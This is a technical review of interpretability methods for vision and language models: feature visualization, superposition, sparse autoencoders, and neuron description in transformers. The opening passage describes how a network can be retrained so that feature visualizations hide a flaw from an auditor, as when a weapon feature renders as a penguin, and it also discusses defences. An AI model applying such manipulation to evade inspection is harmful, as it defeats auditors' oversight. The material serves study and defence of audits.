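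An inspector could find such additions by examining the network's structure. In *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) retrained the existing weights without changing the structure. They aimed to make the search end at an image of their choice while keeping the activations on real images the same. For the "wolf spider" unit of ResNet-50, the new picture showed a Dalmatian's fur and eyes and the green of a tennis ball, but did not reproduce the full composition of the chosen image. The network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.1%.

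Larger networks could be altered with less loss of accuracy. Bareeva and colleagues changed the preferred input of a "cat" unit into a picture of a goldfish in 16 networks of different sizes. Accuracy fell by 30 to 51 percentage points in the narrowest networks and by 2 to 5 points in the widest.

They also staged an audit of a weapon classifier built on the image model CLIP. Its training labels wrongly marked one type of weapon as harmless. In the original model, the picture of the feature for that weapon showed the weapon clearly, so an auditor could have found the fault. After the alteration, the picture showed a penguin, although the feature still separated images of the weapon from other images perfectly and the classifier still made the same mistake. The classifier recognised other weapons in 98.0% of cases, compared with 99.3% before the alteration.

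As a defence, Bareeva and colleagues propose looking at the real images that activate the unit most. These should still show what the unit detects, because the alteration has to preserve behaviour on real images. Based on the overlap they report, about 91 of the weapon feature's top 100 images stayed the same, as did about 72 of the wolf spider unit's. No penguin appeared in the weapon feature's top 100, but a Dalmatian ranked first for the wolf spider unit, which could mislead someone who looked at only one example.

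This check needs suitable test images, and it isn't secure against every attack. Both papers cite work by Nanfack and colleagues, who manipulated a unit's top natural images by retraining the network. Using both real and synthetic images is therefore safer than using either alone, but not conclusive. Bareeva and colleagues' method assumes the attacker knows roughly where the search will start. Starting the search from photographs, as in the clustering method, might avoid the altered region.

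Geirhos and colleagues consider deliberate deception unlikely in most research, where people have no reason to distrust the networks they study. Deception matters more when an outside auditor has to rely on a network supplied by a company. In either case, these experiments show that a network's accuracy on photographs does little to constrain the picture a search will produce.

### Whether single units are special

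All of this assumes that the single unit is worth explaining. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) questioned this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* with a comparison. Let φ(x) be the list of activations in a layer. Studying unit i means looking for images with a large φ(x)·eᵢ, where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. They replaced eᵢ with a random vector v, which mixes all the units in the layer, and looked for images with a large φ(x)·v.

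Random mixtures of units seemed just as meaningful as single units. In a network trained on digits, the images that most activated one random mixture shared a round stroke at the top, and those for another shared a loop at the lower left. AlexNet gave similar results on photographs. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole rather than in individual units.

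However, they judged the images by eye and looked at only the top few for each direction. If a layer gives similar activations to similar images, the images furthest along any direction will tend to resemble each other, whether or not the network uses that direction.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) repeated the comparison with a measurable criterion. They counted how many labelled concepts matched at least one of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to classify scenes. They then rotated the layer's activations at random, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. The number of matched concepts fell by 80%, even though the rotation preserves all the layer's information and reversing it in the next layer leaves the network's output unchanged. Partial rotations reduced the number less. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations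 via Network Dissection* (2017) reports a significant drop for two other versions of AlexNet, one trained on scenes and one on objects.

Bau and colleagues counted a concept as matched if its overlap with a unit's most active regions exceeded 4%, a lenient threshold. They report that the networks ranked much the same at other thresholds. People judged 71% of the labels in this layer to be good descriptions, compared with 91% for labels written by other people. The labels are therefore imperfect, but this doesn't explain why rotation removes so many of them.

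Rotation does not always cause such a drop. If we rotate the two first-layer units of the running example by 45 degrees, one new unit computes |x₁ − x₂|/√2 and the other (x₁ − x₂)/√2. The first gives the size of the difference and the second also gives its sign, so both are easy to understand. AlexNet's loss of matched concepts is therefore evidence about what AlexNet learned. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports that many interpretable units appear in later networks too, whether or not people had labelled their training images.

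Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, explain when to expect this. A ReLU acts on each unit separately, which encourages features to align with units during training. They call such a set of units a privileged basis. Word embeddings have no such nonlinearity, so one could rotate them and undo the rotation in the next weights without changing what the model computes. The same applies to the main hidden state of a transformer, which each layer reads and adds to. Zhu and Cangelosi visualised single dimensions of a vision transformer's hidden state. These dimensions probably don't form a privileged basis either, so there is less reason to expect each one to have its own meaning than there is for a ReLU unit.

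### More features than units

Even in a privileged basis, a network may have too few units to give each feature its own unit. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

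A network can store two features as opposite directions in one dimension, but this works only if the features are rarely active. The dimension holds h = f₁ − f₂, and the network recovers the features as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). The recovery is exact if at most one feature is active. If both equal 1, they cancel and both outputs are 0. If each feature is independently active on 20% of inputs, both are active on only 4%, so errors are rare.

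Superposition produces polysemantic units. Suppose the first of two units points towards feature 1 in the pentagon. Feature 1 alone gives it an activation of 1, and the two neighbouring features give it 0.31 each, the cosine of 72 degrees. The highest activation, 1.62, comes from all three together. If each feature is independently active on 10% of inputs, all three occur together on one input in a thousand. A search for the maximum would therefore return a rare mixture, and the viewer could not tell which feature matters most.

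Elhage and colleagues also found that small networks can compute absolute values, the same function as the two-pixel unit, while their features are in superposition. They write that it is very unclear what to generalise from these results to real networks. In the image classifiers they discuss, some units match clean features, such as curves, and others are polysemantic.

### Sparse-autoencoder features in vision models

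If features are directions rather than units, one can try to find those directions and interpret them instead. A sparse autoencoder does this by rewriting a layer's activations h as a combination of many more features than there are units. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) gives the standard form. The feature activations are

z = ReLU(Wₑ(h − b)),

and a second matrix turns z back into an approximation ĥ of the original activations. Training minimises

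||h − ĥ||² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …),

so a larger λ forces more of the features to be zero on each input.

Colin and colleagues note that this has become the main remedy for polysemantic units in vision research, and object that earlier comparisons of networks' interpretability relied entirely on neurons. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that researchers have used the method to recover object parts, textures and other attributes from vision models, including CLIP. Zhou and colleagues chose to study features of DINOv3 rather than neurons because superposition makes one neuron encode several concepts, and they write that features are often easier to interpret.

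Clearer features may describe less of the network. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* reports this loss for a network trained on images of patients' cells. Some of the network's original channels responded to both mitochondria and lysosomes, while the new features tended to separate such cell structures. The version that the researchers used for interpretation had about three features active at a time and left 72% of the variation in the activations unexplained. A simple classifier using those features was still 88.2% accurate, compared with 90.3% for the original activations, so most of the lost information was not needed for classification. A smaller λ, with 13 features active at a time, left 24% unexplained.

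The features may also be products of a particular training run of the autoencoder rather than properties of the network. According to the subtitle of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), functional behaviour does not guarantee feature reproducibility. Ordinary neurons do not have this problem, since anyone who examines the same network finds the same neurons.

Studying features instead of neurons leaves the other premises untested. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) explains that the Monosemanticity Score, a common measure of whether a vision feature represents one concept, compares the images that activate the feature most. A feature like ResNet-50's channel 136, which responds most strongly to snow and less strongly to dogs, could therefore get a high score. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that similar top images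 also don't establish that a feature influences the model's output. Some vision transformer features don't correspond to any particular place in the image, and *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* warns that top images may fail to explain them.

*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) offers an alternative that resembles clamped sampling. It gives a vision model a blank white image, switches on one feature inside the model, and has an attached language model describe what the image appears to show. No photograph is involved, so the description can't pick up objects that merely accompany the feature in a dataset. But the language model may fill in details from what it has learned about images, much as the other units of a deep belief net do.

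Directions may not be enough to describe what a network computes. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) notes that scaling up a layer's activations without changing their direction can switch later units on or off. For example, a later unit that computes ReLU(a − 1), where a is a feature's strength, is off at a = 0.8 and on at a = 1.6. A picture of the feature's direction would be the same in both cases, although the rest of the network responds differently.

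## Neurons in language models

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers called the token's embedding. A pixel can brighten gradually, but the vectors between two embeddings usually match no token, so gradient ascent can end at a vector that no text produces.

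Rounding that vector to the nearest token may lose most of the activation. Suppose the two-pixel unit, |x₁ − x₂|, instead receives embeddings that each consist of two numbers, and the vocabulary has only two tokens, (0.4, 0.3) and (−0.5, 0.5). A search among vectors of length 1 may end at (0.71, −0.71), where the activation is 1.41. The nearest token is (0.4, 0.3), whose activation is only 0.1, although the other token would give 1. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) cites an earlier attempt on the language model BERT that had this problem.

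A neuron's response also depends on context. Each layer of a transformer contains an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which contains the neurons. Both add their outputs to a running sum called the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding. A neuron receives the residual stream at one position, so the same word can activate it in one sentence and not in another. A neuron's preferred input is therefore a whole passage together with the position where the neuron responds.

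Many recent models use gated neurons, which have two weight vectors. One gives a weighted sum g, the other gives a weighted sum u, and in Llama 3 models the activation is

a = g × sigmoid(g) × u.

With g = 3 and u = 2, the activation is 5.7. Changing u to −2 gives −5.7, while changing g to −3 instead gives only −0.28. Large activations can therefore be positive or negative, and the two signs correspond to different inputs. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) recommends treating the two signs as separate units.

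### The passages that activate a neuron most

The simplest method, which also applies to language models, is to run the model on a large collection of text and read the passages that activate a neuron most. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce et al., 2021) found that what a neuron seems to respond to can depend on the collection. Among questions from the website Quora, those that most activated neuron 221 were about what songs mean. Among passages from Wikipedia, the most activating ones described historical events and began with a date. Among sentences from novels, they described people taking things such as a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a pocket or bag.

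Bolukbasi and colleagues then examined sets of ten sentences from four collections. Two people looked for a pattern in each set. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, compared with 14% of sets chosen at random. But a neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. For random directions, which mix all the neurons, they found a pattern in 82% of sets, so neurons had no advantage.

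The researchers explain the illusion partly by the geometry of BERT's vectors. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the space. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore often close together and share a topic, which can change from one collection to another. A few unusual sentences also appeared repeatedly among the top activations. In the Quora collection, the 1% of sentences furthest from the others accounted for 48% of all top activations, although the illusion persisted after the researchers removed them.

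Some directions did have a consistent meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each collection into five bands by activation and counted how often common tokens appeared in each band. For about 1.6% of neuron-token pairs, the token's frequency either rose steadily with activation in all four collections or fell steadily in all four. If the order of the bands were random, this would happen about once in 100 million cases.

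The "neurons" in this study are the 768 numbers in BERT's final vector for the [CLS] token, which stands for the whole sentence. They probably don't form a privileged basis, so the result about random directions may not apply to MLP neurons. The dependence of readings on the collection of inputs is a more general problem, which is why Wilam asks researchers to state which population of inputs a reading describes.

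### Searching over tokens

Thompson and colleagues search for a passage directly, replacing one token at a time. To keep the text readable, they maximise

f(t) − λ × (average surprise of the tokens in t),

where f(t) is the neuron's activation on passage t. The surprise of a token is −log p, where p is the probability that a language model gives it after the preceding tokens.

This penalty acts as a prior, as the image penalties did. For a passage of n tokens, the average surprise is −log p(t)/n, so the best passage also maximises

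p(t) exp(βf(t)), with β = n/λ.

Thompson and colleagues didn't know in advance which λ would give a useful passage, so their algorithm, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization, keeps eight passages, one for each of eight values of λ from 0.1 to 10. It works as follows:

1. Start with random passages of 12 tokens.
2. For each passage, use the gradient to estimate how much each possible token replacement would raise the objective. Keep the 512 most promising tokens at each position.
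3. Make 32 copies of each passage, and in each copy replace one randomly chosen position with one of its promising tokens.
4. Run the model on all the copies and compute the true objective for each.
5. For each λ, keep the best copy.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds, discard all but one passage so that the search can escape from a local maximum.

The search uses the gradient only to find candidate replacements and chooses between them by running the forward computation, so it always works with real text. Each round tests 256 passages, and a full run took about 200 seconds on one graphics processor.

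The result is a series of passages in which those that activate the neuron more strongly are less readable. The table shows some of them for neuron 0 in layer 2 of the language model Pythia-12B. Perplexity, the exponential of the average surprise, is about 40 for an average 12-token passage of the training data.

| Perplexity | Activation |
|---|---|
| 42 | −0.05 |
| 82 | 2.59 |
| 263 | 3.93 |
| 2,057 | 5.89 |
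| 156,520 | 6.71 |

Thompson and colleagues treat passages with a perplexity below about 400 as resembling the training data. The most active passage here is gibberish.

Above an activation of 5, one neuron in layer 10 responded almost only to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.", including the Spanish "ejemplo". The search also found misspellings such as "exmaple" and combinations such as "ie example, if", which would be very hard to find in a collection of real text. These inputs suggest that the neuron adds up evidence from several separate phrases. Below 5, many unrelated passages activated it, so "example" describes only its strongest activations.

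A single run of the search is unreliable. Across 60 runs for this neuron, the highest activation each run found ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Searches for digit units usually reached the same peak from different starts, but a search that replaces one token at a time easily gets stuck. For example, if a word that would raise the activation consists of two tokens, swapping in only one of them may lower it.

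The search is most useful for finding unusual triggers. At an average surprise of 4, it found activations 1 to 1.5 higher than any in 500 million tokens of training data. But when Thompson and colleagues limited the search to readable passages, scanning 100 million tokens gave slightly stronger responses for random directions in the residual stream.

### Which words caused a response

Thompson and colleagues traced a neuron's response within one passage by trying 32 replacements for each token and recording how far the activation fell. This applies occlusion to text, with several fill values instead of one. A neuron in layer 2 depended mainly on tokens near the end of the passage, while neurons in layers 12 and 17 also depended on earlier ones.

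One can also trace a response through attention. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, do this for the features of a transcoder, which learns to imitate an MLP layer. An attention block has several heads, each of which copies information between positions. The contribution of an earlier token to a feature through one head is

(attention weight) × (what the head copies from the token, projected onto the feature's incoming weights).

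One feature in layer 12 of the model Gemma-2-2B activated on words that seemed to have little in common. The trace showed that these words referred to things already mentioned, and that earlier tokens such as "the", "this" and "former" contributed strongly to the response. The activations alone had not revealed this, because a neuron or feature may fire several tokens after the cause. But the formula takes the attention weights as given, so it doesn't explain why the head attended to those earlier tokens.

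### Weights projected onto the vocabulary

We can also show a neuron's incoming weights as text without running the model, by computing the dot product w·e of its weight vector w with the embedding e of each token in the vocabulary and listing the tokens with the highest scores. These scores are the text counterpart of a first-layer filter.

They are exact if the neuron receives only the token's embedding. In a transformer, it receives

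residual stream = e + (outputs of attention) + (outputs of earlier MLPs),

so its weighted sum is w·e plus a term for everything that earlier blocks have added. Even in the first layer, attention usually comes before the MLP. The model also rescales the residual stream before the neurons receive it, which can change the order of the tokens. For a gated neuron, each of the two weight vectors has its own list.

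Deeper in the network, the earlier blocks may matter more than the embedding. Golimblevskaia and colleagues examined two features that activate on the word "all". For the feature in layer 18, the projection correctly gave "All", "all" and "ALL". In a passage, the embedding contributed 60.67 to this feature, and the next largest contribution was 8.39. For the feature in layer 20, the projection gave "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activated it. That feature received 8.91 from the embedding of "all" and 8.03 from the layer 18 feature.

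Multiplying through the earlier layers to include such contributions brings back the problem of summed filters. Every token would score 0 for the two-pixel unit, even one that activates it strongly.

### What a neuron does to the output

The methods so far show what makes a neuron fire. A neuron also changes the model's prediction of the next token through its outgoing weights. The model uses a matrix to turn the final residual stream into a score for each token, called a logit. Multiplying the neuron's outgoing weights by this matrix gives a second list of words, those the neuron directly promotes or suppresses. This list is exact for neurons in the last layer, apart from a final rescaling, but for neurons in earlier layers it leaves out what later layers do with the neuron's output.

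The words that activate a feature can be quite different from the words it promotes. One feature in layer 21 of Gemma-2-2B activates on words such as "on" and on certain verbs, but Golimblevskaia and colleagues found that its main effect is to produce phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on". They cite Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025), who showed that descriptions of features improve when they include both what activates a feature and what it promotes.

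Switching a neuron on during text generation also shows what the neuron affects rather than what activates it. In a deep belief net, sampling with a unit clamped on produces inputs that accompany the unit's activity. A language model, by contrast, generates text from left to right, so fixing a neuron changes only the text that follows.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used this kind of intervention on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They asked the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" One neuron in layer 23 had an automatically generated description about the word "is" in statements about state capitals. For most of the questions, multiplying this neuron's activation by a factor between 0 and 2 could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state. The description gives what activates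 the neuron, and the intervention shows that the neuron's role is to make the model name a capital.

*ADAG* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, automatically describes both the input tokens that activate each group of neurons and the outputs to which the group contributes. A language model then summarises the two descriptions.

### Descriptions written by another model

Large models have too many neurons for people to read the top passages for each. Bills and colleagues introduced the standard automatic procedure in 2023, using GPT-4 to describe neurons in the much smaller GPT-2:

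1. Collect the passages that activate the neuron most, and record its activation at every token.
2. Give these to a language model and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give only the description to a language model and ask it to predict the neuron's activations on other text. The better the predictions, the higher the description's score.

Choi and colleagues (2024) later refined these steps by fine-tuning a smaller model to write the descriptions. As Arora and colleagues explain, this system generates 20 descriptions per neuron and keeps the one that best predicts the neuron's activations.

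Golimblevskaia and colleagues report that Puri and colleagues (2025) found this kind of score takes little compute but misses many faults in descriptions. A description of the Pythia neuron that responds to "for example" could have such a fault. If it were based on the neuron's top passages, it would predict strong activations well but miss the unrelated passages that activate the neuron moderately. The score would be too high if the scoring text also came mostly from the top passages. Golimblevskaia and colleagues add that the description depends on the text collection, the instructions and the model that writes it. They also warn that using one opaque model to explain another may produce unfaithful explanations.

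Puri and colleagues' evaluation framework, FADE, replaces the single score with four:

- Clarity measures whether a language model can use the description to write new text that activates the unit.
- Responsiveness measures whether real text that matches the description activates the unit more than other text does.
- Purity measures whether the unit activates only on text that matches the description.
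- Faithfulness measures whether changing the unit's activation changes how often the described concept appears in the model's output.

Testing a description on new text is stricter than checking whether it fits the passages it came from. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) has a language model propose a hypothesis about a neuron, then write passages that should activate it and others that shouldn't. On neurons from weight-sparse models, such as those of Gao and colleagues, the descriptions reached a validation accuracy of 75%. This result may not carry over to neurons in ordinary models.

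### Descriptions from weights and circuits

*Circuit Insights* proposes two alternatives to reading top passages. The first, WeightLens, mainly uses weights. It projects a feature's incoming weights onto the vocabulary and keeps the tokens that score far above the rest. It then finds the earlier features with unusually strong connections to this one and adds the tokens that describe them. Finally, it runs the model on each candidate token alone and discards those that don't activate the feature. This step would reject "Penh" for the feature that activates on "all".

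WeightLens can describe only features that respond to particular tokens without context. It found validated descriptions for 58.8% of the features studied in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. Even validated descriptions may be incomplete. For example, one feature activates on code that draws plots with the Python library matplotlib. WeightLens found the token "receptor", which does activate the feature, but rejected "plots" because that word had no effect on its own.

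CircuitLens accounts for context by tracing each of a feature's activations through the attention heads, hiding the words that did not contribute, and grouping the passages by which earlier features and heads caused the activation. A language model then describes each group and combines the descriptions. Passages on different topics can therefore fall into the same group if they activate the feature for the same reason.

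The table gives average scores for Gemma-2-2B, calculated from the published results for ten layers. MaxAct* describes features from their top passages. The first two rows concern features that respond to particular tokens, so they are not comparable with the last three.

| Method | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeightLens | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
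| MaxAct*, same features | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| CircuitLens, 2.3 billion tokens of text | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| MaxAct*, 2.3 billion tokens | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| CircuitLens, 24 million tokens | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.03 |

WeightLens gives clearer descriptions but has lower purity, probably because it misses responses that depend on context. CircuitLens does better than MaxAct* on every measure except faithfulness when both use the same amount of text, but matches it only on clarity when using about a hundredth as much.

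All the faithfulness scores are close to zero. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suggest that changing one transcoder feature rarely has a large effect because the model contains redundant features. Even so, the low scores mean that these descriptions are poor predictors of a feature's effect on the output. The comparison also uses language models as judges and covers transcoder features rather than raw neurons.

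### Whether single neurons are usable units

Most researchers have moved from neurons to learned features because of superposition. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first published in 2024) compared 100 random sparse autoencoder features with 100 random neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet. The features' activations were significantly more interpretable and more specific, while neurons typically activated in several unrelated contexts. *Darkness Visible* (2026) classifies 27 neurons in one MLP layer as individually legible and about 3,040 as entangled.

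Arora and colleagues tested something different: whether a small set of neurons can account for a particular behaviour. The task was subject–verb agreement, such as continuing "The parents" with "are" instead of "is". They measured the difference between the two verbs' logits, m, and replaced every neuron outside a chosen set with its average activation. The faithfulness of the set is

(m with only the set intact − m with nothing intact) / (m of the full model − m with nothing intact).

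The faithfulness is 0.95 if the full model gives a difference of 4, keeping only the set intact gives 3.8, and keeping nothing intact gives 0. They also checked that the behaviour disappears when only the set is replaced.

In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both measures, similar to the number of sparse-autoencoder features needed. Earlier comparisons had used the output of the MLP, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together. Using the neurons' own activations made the set about a hundred times smaller. Ranking the neurons with a better method, RelP, eliminated the remaining difference in size between the neuron and feature sets. RelP is a form of relevance propagation that holds parts of the nonlinear computation fixed at their values for the current input, then multiplies each activation by its gradient.

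For the question about Dallas, the same method selected 257 neurons. The researchers sorted 23 with meaningful descriptions into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing the activations of each group except "state" changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's name. This is good evidence that the groups matter, but most of the 257 neurons remain uninterpreted. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

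Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many learned features closely match single neurons. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its incoming and outgoing weights both closely match those of one neuron. In late layers of Gemma 3 models, neuron features accounted for 57.9% of feature activations in the smallest model and 82.8% in the largest. Many of the features that appeared in both of two training runs with different random starts also matched neurons. With 32,000 features per transcoder, 9,800 appeared in both runs, and 7,600 of these matched neurons. With a million features, 22,000 appeared in both runs, and 10,500 of these matched neurons.

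They also compared how each transcoder and the original MLP respond to small changes in their input. Neuron features alone agreed with the MLP about as well as the whole transcoder did, with a similarity of about 0.3. The remaining features reached about 0.05. Learned features that match no neuron may therefore reflect the transcoder's training more than the model's computation.

A neuron may still have more than one meaning. In an automatic test, neurons' strongest activations were about as interpretable as those of transcoder features, but neurons did noticeably worse when the test included weaker activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied mainly strong activations and ran no systematic evaluation with people. Their results are much weaker for early layers, where few features match neurons.

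Some concepts have no dedicated neuron. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers chose the neuron and the transcoder feature that best detected it. The neurons scored 0.988 on average, where 1 is perfect detection. But in ordinary text, the transcoder feature's strongest activation was in response to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the neuron's almost never was. A neuron can therefore help detect a phrase even when other text activates it more strongly.

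When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 respond, and none is specific to that colour. The passages that most activate any one of these neurons would show a mixture of topics. Transcoder features that combine two to four neurons do separate "red" from the neurons' other meanings.
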